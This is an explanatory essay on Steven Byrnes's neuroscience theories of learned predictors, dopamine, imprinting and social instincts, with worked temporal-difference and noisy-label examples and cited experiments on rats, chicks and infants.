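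Suppose a meal always has three stages. The diner rides a bus, sits at a table and then lifts the first forkful, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the sequence. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the estimates develop like this:

| After meal | Bus | Table | First forkful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Eventually | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

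At the second meal, the target for the table is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. That is half the correct value, but closer than the starting estimate of 0. As the estimate for the forkful improves, so does the target for the table, and then the target for the bus.

The reward's influence moves back only one stage per meal, which would be far too slow for a brain that took a step every 0.3 seconds. Byrnes calculates that at this rate someone would need about 10 million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. He thinks learned concepts solve this problem. The idea "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the bus ride to the first bite, so one meal can be enough to connect it to food.

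In a June 2026 revision, he added that the brain must sometimes skip an update. For example, someone may be considering a step in a maths problem when an alarm reminds her of an appointment. Her feelings about the appointment aren't evidence about the maths, so the brain shouldn't use the thought of the appointment as the target for the thought before it.

### The next override or the sum of rewards

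Byrnes thinks one long-term predictor in the brain predicts valence, his term for a signal that rates the current thought or plan as good or bad. A man who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no warmth for the first thirty seconds. According to Byrnes, the brainstem defers to a prediction of positive valence during that time, which keeps him walking, and the warmth of the sweater then provides the override.

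Standard temporal-difference learning adds rewards together, so *V* estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards. Byrnes's circuit instead uses the override's value as the target when there is an override, and the next prediction otherwise, so the predictor learns to predict only the value of the next override. This is better for enzymes because the body has to prepare for the next meal, not every future meal.

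Choosing between the sum and the switch is harder for valence. If a stubbed toe hurts at a constant −1 per second, the sum without discounting is −20 for a pain that lasts 20 seconds and −40 for one that lasts 40. The switch gives −1 for both. Byrnes prefers the switch because he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and couldn't tell which was which five minutes later. He concedes that a sum could produce the same behaviour with a more complicated reward function. The two methods give the same result in a game like Go, where the only reward comes at the end.

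Byrnes argues that the switch still allows planning. Suppose someone knows that eating a jelly bean today will cause a monster to bite off her arm tomorrow. The next override is still the pleasant taste, but he says she won't eat it, because she will think about tomorrow and the thought will make the plan seem bad. This is plausible, but it makes foresight depend on what she happens to think about, which the circuit doesn't explain.

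Overrides of valence can also be less independent of predictors than an override triggered by food in the mouth. Byrnes thinks laughter is innately pleasant, but a person lying alone in bed can laugh at a remembered joke. The override then depends partly on other predictors, which the memory has activated.

### When bootstrapped targets converge

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that temporal-difference learning converges under certain conditions. The prediction has to be a weighted sum of fixed inputs, none of which is itself a weighted sum of the others. The learner has to update on situations in the order it meets them and keep returning to all of them. The learning rate has to shrink over time, but slowly enough that its values add up to infinity.

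Discounting is essential to the proof. An error of 1 in the next prediction makes the target wrong by only γ, so errors shrink as they pass back from one situation to another. The final estimates can still be poor if no weighted sum of the inputs fits the true values well. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a conference paper on the same work, shows that for the simple rule above, the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that the inputs allow, or ten times if γ is 0.9.

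The estimates can grow without limit if the learner doesn't sample situations as they naturally occur. Suppose a single input line carries 1 in one situation and 2 in the next, so that the two estimates are *w* and 2*w*. No reward ever comes, so the correct weight is 0. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, an update on the step from the first situation to the second multiplies the weight by:

1 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2 − 1) = 1.08

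If the learner trains only on this step, a weight of 1 grows to about 47 after 50 updates and 2,200 after 100, because each increase in the estimate raises the target even more. If the learner trained equally often on the step from the second situation, which ends the sequence with no reward, each of those updates would multiply the weight by 0.6, and the weight would shrink towards 0.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that, for any way of sampling situations that differs from their natural frequencies, some problem makes the learner diverge. Leemon Baird published a counterexample with similar implications in 1995. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a predictor that diverged even with natural sampling because its output wasn't a weighted sum. They called it somewhat contrived and left open whether a neural network could diverge in the same way.

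The proof doesn't cover Byrnes's model of the brain, in which the inputs include concepts that keep changing. His circuit also has no discounting, so only overrides keep its predictions from settling at an arbitrary value.

### Dopamine

The expression in brackets in the temporal-difference rule is the reward prediction error. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal this error. Once the system has been trained on the three-stage meal, an unexpected bus ride produces a positive error because the estimate rises from 0. The food produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and a missing meal produces 0 − 1 = −1. Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. They fire in response to unexpected juice, but after training they fire in response to the cue that predicts it, and their activity falls if the juice doesn't arrive.

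Researchers still disagree about what these signals do. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded from a review of the evidence and experiments on dopamine-depleted rats that dopamine causes neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it. They proposed that it makes rewards and their cues attractive, a property they call incentive salience. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine instead helps an animal work out the likely causes of an important event after it happens. Defenders of the prediction-error theory have replied that the theory fits such results if the model represents the time between rewards properly.

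In Byrnes's theory, dopamine does more than signal errors in predicting reward. He proposes dozens to hundreds of long-term predictors, mostly in parts of the striatum and amygdala, for reactions such as goosebumps, freezing and the release of cortisol, a stress hormone. Each would get its supervisory signal from the steering subsystem through its own dopamine neurons. If a mouse freezes in terror, the predictor for freezing should have had a higher output, so a burst of dopamine makes sense there even though nothing good has happened. Byrnes cites a 2020 paper by Verharen and colleagues on dopamine neurons that fire during unpleasant events, and he places such predictors in four of the five regions these neurons supply. He admits he lacks solid evidence for this arrangement, and he dropped one supporting study after neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that its results had another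 explanation.

### Salt-deprived rats

Berridge later tested theories of learned value with Mike Robinson. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013), they trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. Now and then a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon turned away or retreated from the lever. A second lever predicted sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled that lever, while a third predicted nothing.

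After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body behave as if it lacked salt. The next day, they showed the rats the levers without any salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Several days later, when the rats had recovered, they partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted such strong salt water since the day of the test.

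A predictor of reward alone can't easily explain this. Suppose the lever's learned value is −1 and salt is now worth +1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value would rise to −0.6 after one taste, −0.28 after two and −0.02 after three, and would become positive only after the fourth. The rats changed their behaviour before the first taste. Byrnes argued in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an early post that he now considers outdated, that the result rules out any reinforcement learner that learns what is rewarding only from past rewards. It doesn't rule out one that can imagine an outcome and evaluate it with the true reward function, though he doubts that brains can do this.

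*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang et al., 2009) had proposed that the body's current state adjusts a cue's learned value. In Robinson and Berridge's version, the brain adds log κ to the learned value, where κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned and much larger when it needs salt. If the learned value is −2 and κ is 100, the new value is about +2.6. This formula describes the reversal, but the brain still has to apply the adjustment to the salt lever and not to the other two. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever brings back a memory of the salty taste, and that the brain re-evaluates that taste in the animal's current state.

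Byrnes gives a similar explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) and adds a mechanism the brain could use. During training, the taste of salt served as the supervisory signal for a predictor, perhaps one that controls salivation. The predictor learned to respond to the lever, and its output means "salt is coming" whether or not the rat needs salt. A fixed circuit can combine this output with a measure of the body's salt level and produce positive valence when the level is low. A single prediction of reward would have recorded only that the lever was bad, not that it predicted salt.

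Rats' responses to the taste itself also depend on their need for salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons normally fell below its resting level. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, salt produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. But those rats were tasting salt, so the study doesn't show how a lever could have the same effect.

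Byrnes isn't certain of his explanation. The rats may once have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food, in which case an ordinary predictor of valence could have generalised from that experience. He considers this less likely because of other experiments.

Rats don't always adjust so quickly. In an experiment that Byrnes cites from Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the researchers later made them thirsty and disconnected both devices, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. They preferred the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

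Byrnes thinks the main difference is timing. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He suggests that predictors of bodily signals work only a few seconds ahead, while the predictor of valence works much further ahead. Balleine's early work supports this. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap.

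Another experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, from 1983, suggests that rats can learn to expect salt from a place rather than from an action. The rats had access to salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the researchers made the rats crave salt and sealed the doors, the two groups pressed the lever equally often. Rats that had tasted the salt water more often during training pressed more. Byrnes's explanation is that being in the cage predicted salt without any delay, which made the rats eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to try.

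In people, predictors of bodily signals may work further ahead. Dickinson once ate watermelon in Sicily, drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he happily set off to buy more watermelon, and felt sick only when he saw the fruit. Byrnes first took this as a sign that predictors of nausea work only a short way ahead. In January 2026, he added that this was too simple, because once Dickinson had tasted the watermelon and gagged, even the distant prospect of eating one would have made him feel sick.

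## From a crude detector to a learned concept

A gosling follows its mother soon after it hatches, although its genes can't describe her specifically. They can specify a proxy detector, a simple fixed circuit that fires on rough correlates of what matters. Each time the detector fires, it labels that moment for a predictor that receives much richer information about what the gosling sees. The predictor learns what the labelled moments have in common and can come to recognise the mother better than the detector does.

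### How a gosling could learn its mother

Byrnes works through the example of imprinting in geese in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Baby geese imprint on a conspicuous object that they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follow it around. In nature the object is almost always their mother, but goslings separated from her have imprinted on other animals, boots and boxes.

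In Byrnes's explanation, the detector is in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. It fires on anything that looks roughly like a mother according to a few simple rules, which are loose enough that a boot can satisfy them. During the critical period, each firing sends a high supervisory signal to a dedicated predictor. The predictor then changes its connections so that whatever the gosling is looking at will produce a high output in future.

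After the critical period, the steering subsystem always sends this predictor an error of zero, so its connections stop changing. If training continued, every goose that set off the detector would become another example of a mother. Each gosling's predictor retains the appearance of its own mother, even though the detector can be identical in every gosling.

A fixed circuit can then use the predictor's output, which arrives on a known line, to reward the gosling for being near its mother, looking at her and planning to get closer.

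Byrnes considers this account plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know whether it is correct. Its fixed deadline is probably too simple. Patrick Bateson and others found that chicks stay able to imprint for longer if they haven't seen a suitable object, and that they can sometimes form a second attachment later. The end of training may therefore depend on what the bird has already learned as well as on its age.

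### Learning from labels that are often wrong

A predictor can become more accurate than the detector that trains it. Suppose half of a gosling's sightings are of its mother, and the detector fires on 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Its labels are then right for 90 per cent of the sightings of the mother and 80 per cent of the others, or 85 per cent overall.

The predictor learns the average label for each context. If its inputs distinguish the mother from everything else, its output settles at 0.9 for her and 0.2 for other things. A fixed circuit that responds only to outputs above 0.5 will then be right every time. The detector's mistakes are independent from one sighting to the next, so they average out as the predictor learns from many sightings. Even ten sightings of each kind usually bring the two averages to within about 0.1 of their final values, which is close enough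 to separate them.

Now suppose there are boots in the yard, and that the detector fires on them as often as it does on the mother.

| What the gosling sees | How often the detector fires | How often the label is right | Output the predictor learns | Response with a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its mother | 90% | 90% | 0.9 | Follows, correctly |
| Other things | 20% | 80% | 0.2 | Ignores, correctly |
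| Boots | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | Follows, wrongly |

The predictor may be able to tell boots from geese, but its labels don't train it to treat them differently. If the three kinds of sighting are equally common, the detector is right 60 per cent of the time and the predictor can't do better than 67 per cent, no matter how long it trains. But if the detector fired on only 60 per cent of boots, the predictor would learn to predict 0.6 for them, and a cutoff of 0.75, which evolution could set over many generations, would exclude them.

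### How much noise a learner can tolerate

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird worked out a general condition for learning from randomly wrong labels in 1988. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A rule that misclassifies a share *d* of all cases will then disagree with the labels at a rate of:

η + *d*(1 − 2η)

If η, the probability that a label is wrong, is 0.15, a perfect rule disagrees with 15 per cent of the labels, and a rule that is wrong in a tenth of cases disagrees with 22 per cent. As long as η is below one half, the best rule disagrees with the fewest labels. At one half, every rule disagrees with half the labels, so the labels contain no information about which rule is best. Above one half, the worst rule has the fewest disagreements.

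Angluin and Laird also calculated how many examples a learner needs. If one of *N* candidate rules is correct, and the learner chooses the rule with the fewest disagreements, the following number is enough:

*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

Here ε is the error rate the learner can tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. In this formula, labels that are wrong 15 per cent of the time double the number of examples needed without noise, and labels that are wrong 40 per cent of the time multiply it by 25. A poor detector can still train a good predictor, but this may take more examples than an animal gets in its lifetime or during a critical period.

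The gosling's detector makes its two kinds of mistake at different rates, a case that Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues studied in 2013. Let *m* now be the share of mothers that the detector misses and *f* the share of other things that set it off. The average label for a context *x* is:

E[*s* | *x*] = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*) × P(mother | *x*)

The average label rises with the probability that *x* is the mother as long as *m* + *f* is less than 1, which means the detector fires at a higher rate on mothers than on other things. This can hold even if the detector misses most mothers. If it fires on 40 per cent of mothers and 5 per cent of other things, the predictor learns to output 0.4 for mothers and 0.05 for other things, and any cutoff between those values separates the groups perfectly.

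The formula assumes that, within each group, the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the predictor's inputs. Boots break this assumption, and the mother might too. Suppose the detector misses her whenever she turns her head away. If the predictor has an input line for "head turned away", it can learn a low output for those moments. With detailed enough inputs and enough training, it would learn to imitate the detector, including its mistakes. Rich inputs therefore help only if they don't reveal when the detector will be wrong. A predictor can meet this condition by using different cues from the detector, or by relying on inputs that already represent the mother as the same object from every angle.

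### Chicks with damaged forebrains

Gabriel Horn's group at Cambridge found that imprinting in chicks involves at least two processes. The researchers hatched chicks in the dark, showed them a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, and later measured which object each chick tried to approach. Damage to a small forebrain region, now called the intermediate medial mesopallium, prevented chicks from acquiring a preference, or made them lose it if the damage came after training.

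The chicks could still learn other things. In a 1986 experiment by Mark Johnson and Horn, chicks with this damage learned to press a pedal that made an attractive object appear, but they later showed no preference for the object.

Horn and Brian McCabe reported in 1984 that the damage also severely impaired the preference of chicks trained on the red box, but had little effect on chicks trained on the fowl. Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Horn explained why in 1985. They tested chicks either 2 or 24 hours after training, and found that the preference for the fowl was stronger at 24 hours, whichever object the chicks had been trained on. Chicks evidently have some preference for things that look like hens, even if they have never seen one. Later tests suggested that the head and neck matter most, and that a stuffed duck or polecat is about as attractive as a fowl.

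These results support the division between a crude innate preference and a learned one for a particular object, but they fit another part of Byrnes's account less well. If the preference for heads and necks supplied the training labels, a chick shouldn't imprint on a red box, which has neither. That preference also becomes stronger after the chick has started to learn. Chicks may therefore have a second, even less selective detector that fires on any conspicuous moving object and trains the predictor, while the preference for hens mainly steers the chick towards the right object. The lesions show which brain regions chicks need for learning, but they don't identify the source of the teaching signal.

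Imprinting might not need a dedicated detector. *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for curiosity. When raised together, the agents spontaneously developed imprinting behaviour. Curiosity could explain why a chick becomes attached to whatever it grows up with, but not why a chick that has never seen a fowl prefers a stuffed one to a box.

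### Newborns and faces

Johnson and John Morton proposed a similar two-process account of face recognition in 1991. The first process, Conspec, is an innate and probably subcortical mechanism that makes newborns turn towards face-like patterns. The second, Conlern, is a learning system in the cortex. Because Conspec keeps bringing faces into view, Conlern gets plenty of them to learn from and gradually takes over.

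Their main evidence came from babies in the first hour of life. Johnson, Morton and two colleagues slowly moved head-shaped boards past each baby, and found that babies followed a board with a simple drawing of a face further than one with scrambled features or no features. In older babies, this tendency declined during the second month, roughly when the cortex might be expected to start controlling the eyes.

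Preferences also become more selective with age. Very young infants look longer at dots arranged like a face than at the same dots upside down, according to *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults*. Older infants prefer real faces to patterns that merely resemble them. We would expect this order if a crude detector came first and a learned concept followed. One group reported that fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy already respond more to face-like patterns, but other researchers have criticised the group's methods.

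The newborns' detector may respond to top-heavy patterns in general rather than to faces specifically. Chiara Turati, Francesca Simion and colleagues found in 2002 that newborns preferred patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns didn't look like faces. This preference would still be a useful proxy for detecting faces if they are the most common top-heavy things a baby sees up close, but it would be a poor one if the baby were surrounded by other top-heavy objects, such as toys.

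Conspec can help the cortex learn by turning the baby's head so that faces make up more of what the baby sees. The cortex could then learn about faces by predicting its inputs, without the label that the detector sends in Byrnes's account of the gosling. But connecting the resulting concept to an innate reaction, such as a smile, would still require a signal indicating when a face was present. The experiments on monkeys' superior colliculus leave it unsettled whether Conspec can provide that signal without help from the cortex.

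### Learning to recognise hands

A computer model described in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) shows most clearly that the indirect route can work. The researchers wanted to explain how infants learn to recognise hands, which are hard to find in an image because they are small and constantly change shape. A system that only detects statistical regularities in its input may never single them out.

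Ullman and colleagues gave their model a built-in detector for "mover events", in which a moving part of the image reaches a still part, which then moves or changes. The detector doesn't need to recognise objects, because it only compares motion in neighbouring parts of the image. Hands cause many mover events when they pick things up or put them down. Other things can cause them too, such as a ball that knocks over a cup, so mover events are an imperfect label for hands.

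According to Ullman's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the training videos showed people moving around, moving their hands and handling objects. Nobody marked the hands. The model treated the moving region in each mover event as a likely example of a hand, and learned what these regions looked like and where they were relative to the rest of the body. It could then find hands in still images, which lack the original motion cue. At first it mainly found hands that were handling objects, as one would expect, since the detector had selected examples of that kind. Mover events trained the model better than the other cues the researchers tried.

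The model then learned to tell where people were looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so each mover event indicates a likely direction of gaze. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* explains that the model took an image of the person's face at the start of the event and learned to associate it with the direction from the face to the point of contact. Ullman and colleagues tested the model on 700 images of eight people, each time training it without the person in the test images. Its accuracy was close to that of adults under similar conditions.

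The gaze model used face detection as well as mover events. Ullman and colleagues assumed that infants can already detect faces, so they gave the model an existing face detector. The experiment therefore shows that two simple cues can teach a program something that neither detects, but it doesn't explain where the ability to detect faces comes from.

It is also less clear that infants learn this way. Michael Frank and colleagues showed videos to children between 3 and 30 months old, who looked more at hands when the actions became more complex. But this effect grew with age, so it could be a result of learning about hands as easily as a cause.

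### How the predictor can surpass its detector

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, made this experiment part of a broader theory. They argued that the brain optimises many cost functions, or measures of error to be reduced through learning, and that the genome specifies some of them through simple detectors. These "bootstrap cost functions" reduce the amount of data an animal needs and direct its learning towards things that matter to it but don't stand out statistically.

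Marblestone and colleagues suggest that a detector could guide learning in the brain by supplying a reward for a local network or a label for a simple classifier. It could also select what a prediction-based learner sees, much as Conspec does. They cite indigo buntings, which memorise the pattern of the night sky while in the nest and use it months later to migrate. Like imprinting, this stores information at one stage of life for a fixed system to use at a later stage.

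They also discuss the objection that a trained system can only be as good as its training data. They reply first that the learner can use cues the detector doesn't. Once the hand model has learned what hands look like, it can recognise one that isn't moving. They also reply that several detectors can train each other. A hand in an unusual pose may be hard to recognise by its shape but easy to find at the end of an arm, so the part of the model that uses the body's position can label that hand for the part that uses its shape.

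Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proved a related theorem in 1998. It applies when a learner has two sets of cues and, within each category, one set provides no information about the other. A rule that uses the first set and is only slightly better than chance can then train an accurate predictor that uses the second. The training examples can be unlabelled, but the learning algorithm must tolerate random noise. Because the cues are independent within each category, the first rule's mistakes act as random noise in the second predictor's training. Real cues are rarely fully independent. A glove changes a hand's appearance but not its position, but poor light may hide both the hand and the arm.

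### Learning from the right moment

A predictor can also attach a detector's label to the wrong thought. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that he is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider scuttles across the edge of his vision. His brainstem detects the spider and triggers a jolt of arousal. If the predictor learned from whatever was active in his cortex at that moment, it would associate the jolt with Taylor Swift.

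He proposes that the brainstem prevents this by controlling attention. The detector triggers an orienting reflex that turns the eyes and head towards the spider. It also forces the cortex to attend to what the eyes are seeing, which ends the daydream. The predictor then learns from thoughts about the spider and later responds to similar thoughts, such as thoughts about a spider's web or the corner of the basement where he saw one.

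Byrnes adds that the predictor learns only while the cortex is attending to vision. In the delta rule, this amounts to an extra factor *g*:

*w* ← *w* + α*g*(*s* − *y*)*x*

The factor is 1 when the person is attending to the visual input and 0 when they are imagining or remembering something. During a daydream, the predictor's weights don't change, but it still produces an output, so the thought of a spider can be unpleasant.

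The delta rule could correct the Taylor Swift mistake without this mechanism, because most daydreams about her don't coincide with a spider. The greater danger is that imagination would erase what the predictor has learned. If the label comes only from the detector, it is 0 whenever someone imagines a spider while looking at a blank wall. With α at 0.2, a weight of 0.9 would fall to about 0.1 after ten such thoughts. People may think about spiders far more often than they see them, so without a gate, the learned fear could fade between encounters.

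Byrnes expects many readers to doubt that imagining something disconnects them from what they see. He replies that attention can jump between the two within a fraction of a second, and that people are bad at noticing the gaps. Introspection is therefore weak evidence against his view, and it doesn't support it either. He is less confident about this part of his theory than about the detectors and predictors. He doesn't know how the brain would implement the gate, though he suggests the brainstem might set the error to zero or use the chemical acetylcholine to control the learning rate.

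### Cannell's proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who cited the Atari-playing program in arguing against Byrnes, proposed a similar way to connect learned concepts to innate reactions. He calls it correlation-guided proxy matching in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). In his account, an old, mostly fixed part of the brain contains a rough version of a concept that the newer, learning part will later develop. During a critical window, the two versions tend to be active at the same times, and this correlation lets the old circuit find and connect to the learned one. Cannell thinks this is why the older parts of the brain duplicate sensory processing.

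In their exchange under *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Cannell applied the idea to sexual attraction. A fixed circuit might detect a rough human shape and some symmetry, but he thinks the full concept is too complex for the superior colliculus to compute. This kind of learning can fail in ways similar to imprinting. Birds raised by another species may later court members of that species, presumably because the circuit made its connection while they were living among them.

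Cannell first suggested that the fixed circuit must later switch its inputs from simple visual signals to the higher visual cortex. Byrnes replied that nothing needs to switch if the detector and the predictor are in different places. The colliculus could send its label to a predictor in the amygdala, and both could send their outputs to the same neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem. As the animal grew older, influence over those neurons could shift from the detector to the predictor. Cannell largely agreed.

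He still doubted that noisy labels would be enough. He asked Byrnes to imagine using labels from a crude program to train an accurate cat detector on pictures, a fifth of which show cats. If the program fires on 90 per cent of the cats and 20 per cent of the other pictures, only 53 per cent of the pictures it selects will show cats. A predictor trained on all the pictures can still learn to output 0.9 for cats and 0.2 for the rest, so it can tell them apart even though cats are rare. But a powerful learner might instead learn whatever combination of details triggers the program, and something new, such as a stuffed animal, might have those details too.

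Cannell's remedy relies on the learner's generative model, which predicts what the learner will see. The learned concept should cover only things that the crude program selects and that the model represents as similar to the examples from the critical period. The model has already learned which features tend to occur together, so it could group front and rear views of a cat as one kind of thing and an unfamiliar stuffed animal as another. This would help with lookalikes that the learner first meets after training, but not with boots that were in the yard from the beginning, because the model would have learned their features as thoroughly as the mother's.

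Cannell expects the old circuit to benefit from any later improvement in the learned concept. This works only if the predictor's inputs keep representing the same thing as the concept improves, because a frozen predictor no longer receives the labels that would correct it.

Engineers might be able to obtain a good detector more easily than evolution could, because evolution had no way to copy a learned circuit from one brain into another. Cannell suggests training one AI system, finding the circuit in its network that represents the desired concept, and using a copy of that circuit as the detector for the next system. But the engineers would first have to identify the right circuit, and any error in it would become an error in the labels.

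### When a second signal disagrees

Some predictors keep learning, so other signals can correct a detector's mistakes. Byrnes illustrates this with young children's fear of strangers, although he doesn't claim his sketch is definitely how it works. He assumes the brainstem has a crude detector for human adults, based on sight, sound and smell, and that when it fires, it causes fear unless the child's predictors indicate safety or comfort.

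When a child first meets a babysitter, her predictors have no particular expectation, so the fixed circuit imposes fear and trains them to expect it. At the next meeting, the child is afraid as soon as she sees him. This time, he stays for an hour and brings a toy. Other circuits detect that the fear has lasted a long time without anything bad happening, and a different predictor responds to the toy by predicting play. Together, these signals switch the brainstem to a relaxed state, which becomes the new supervisory signal. At the third meeting, her predictors indicate comfort, and the brainstem accepts their output.

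The detector hasn't changed, and it still fires at the babysitter as it would at any other adult. The child can now treat him differently because her predictors have inputs that distinguish him from strangers, and a second signal trained them to use those inputs. A gosling that has imprinted on a boot also has distinguishing inputs, but if its predictor really is frozen, no second signal can train it to use them.

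## Signals about what other people feel

Compassion and the desire for admiration depend on what other people feel, which no innate sensor can detect, and small differences matter. If Jun tells Byrnes that Xiu thinks he is cute, Byrnes could react very differently than if Jun names Fang instead, even though the two remarks involve much the same sounds and concepts.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (last revised in May 2026), Byrnes proposes that the brain can train a predictor on its own bodily reactions, because it can measure them. It can then use the predictor's output while thinking about someone else.

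### A punch in someone else's stomach

Suppose one of Byrnes's predictors controls cringing. When someone punches him in the stomach, he cringes, and the predictor receives a high supervisory signal. It learns to respond to the concepts that were active at the time, such as "stomach", "punch" and "me". When he later watches someone punch another man, only some of those concepts are active, so the predictor's output is weaker. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation.

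Unlike empathy in the usual sense, this signal about another person's feelings is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. It doesn't have to lead to kindness, since someone who enjoys an enemy's pain also has to detect that pain. Byrnes thinks ordinary empathy begins when the signal is strong and lasts long enough for fixed circuits to defer to it, so that the observer's own body takes on the feeling.

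The weak output by itself could mean that another man is in pain, or that Byrnes faces a small risk of being punched. A fixed circuit needs some way to distinguish these cases.

### How a fixed circuit could tell whose feeling it is

Byrnes's theory starts with innate detectors for conspecifics, or members of the same species, which respond to things like faces, voices and touch. He is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals have innate behaviours directed at their own species, such as mating and parenting. The detectors all trigger the same brief response in the steering subsystem. Byrnes has called this response the social attention reflex since April 2026, and before that called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Predictors can learn to trigger it too, so it can also occur when someone is only thinking about another person.

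The next component predicts a bodily state such as physiological arousal, which includes a faster heartbeat. Its inputs are the concepts the cortex has learned for bodily feelings, such as stress. The steering subsystem supplies the actual level of arousal as the label. The predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to their own body, because at other times the concept of stress doesn't reliably match the body's real state.

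If Byrnes sees his boss, Zoe, the reflex draws his attention to her and briefly away from his own body. His concepts for feelings then no longer have to match what he feels, so they can respond to what he knows about her. If he has learned that people who smile are usually pleased, her smile weakly activates his concept of pleasure, and a predictor trained on his own pleasure responds. A fixed gate lets this output through only during the reflex, and the circuit beyond the gate treats it as Zoe's feeling.

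The ground truth in this process comes from the crude detector for people and the measured state of Byrnes's own body. He links Zoe's smile to the concept of pleasure only by generalising from what he has learned, and no innate signal indicates whether she is really pleased. If she smiles and then shouts at him, prediction errors can improve his understanding of her, but a good actor could still fool the circuit.

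The brain also needs a separate predictor for how Zoe affects Byrnes. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes Zoe as a tyrant, and a predictor with visual inputs learns to raise Byrnes's arousal whenever she approaches. The predictor that takes bodily concepts as inputs responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed.

The theory implies that innate social reactions can respond directly to what people feel, but not to what they see or think. If Byrnes imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his steering subsystem can't use that information, because it has signals for arousal, pain and goosebumps but not for saxophones.

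### Why the predictor has to stop learning

The predictor would lose its response to other people if it kept learning while Byrnes thought about them. Suppose it has one input line for stress in anyone and another for his own stress. Training on his own stress gives each line a weight of 0.5, so the output is 1 when he is stressed and 0.5 when Zoe is. But his own arousal is low while he calmly watches Zoe, so the delta rule counts the 0.5 as an error and reduces it. If the two situations alternate and the learning rate is 0.2, the output for Zoe's stress falls to 0.17 after ten rounds and 0.07 after twenty, while the output for his own stress stays above 0.8. If learning stops whenever he attends to Zoe, the output for her stress stays at 0.5.

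Byrnes disagrees mainly on this point with Beren Millidge, who argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy needs no special circuit. In Millidge's account, the brain learns to predict reward from its model of the world. An efficient model would use many of the same concepts for oneself and others, because separate sets would need at least twice as much storage and data. The reward predictor would therefore tend to respond to another person's pain somewhat as it does to one's own. This would explain why people empathise more with those who resemble them. Millidge thinks evolution then adjusted this tendency, often by weakening it towards rivals.

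Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that tofu and feta also look alike, but people who like one don't keep liking the other once they have tasted it and found it unpleasant. A baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy watching someone else get one, but the sight provides no touch, so the predictor would soon learn the difference. He accepts that the concepts continue to overlap, since this helps the cortex understand the world, but he argues that the overlap can't keep motivating anyone unless something prevents the predictor from learning that difference.

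Byrnes is right about any learner that gets enough feedback and has inputs that distinguish the two cases. But that means his own theory depends heavily on the gate that stops learning, and he hasn't identified how that gate works.

### Compassion, spite and Rita's opinion

Byrnes's main example of a reaction built from these signals is the compassion/spite circuit. It combines the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure with two other quantities. One is a setting that ranges from enemy to friend. The other is the observer's own arousal on noticing the person, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives no equation, but a simple version would be:

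change in valence = arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × apparent pleasure

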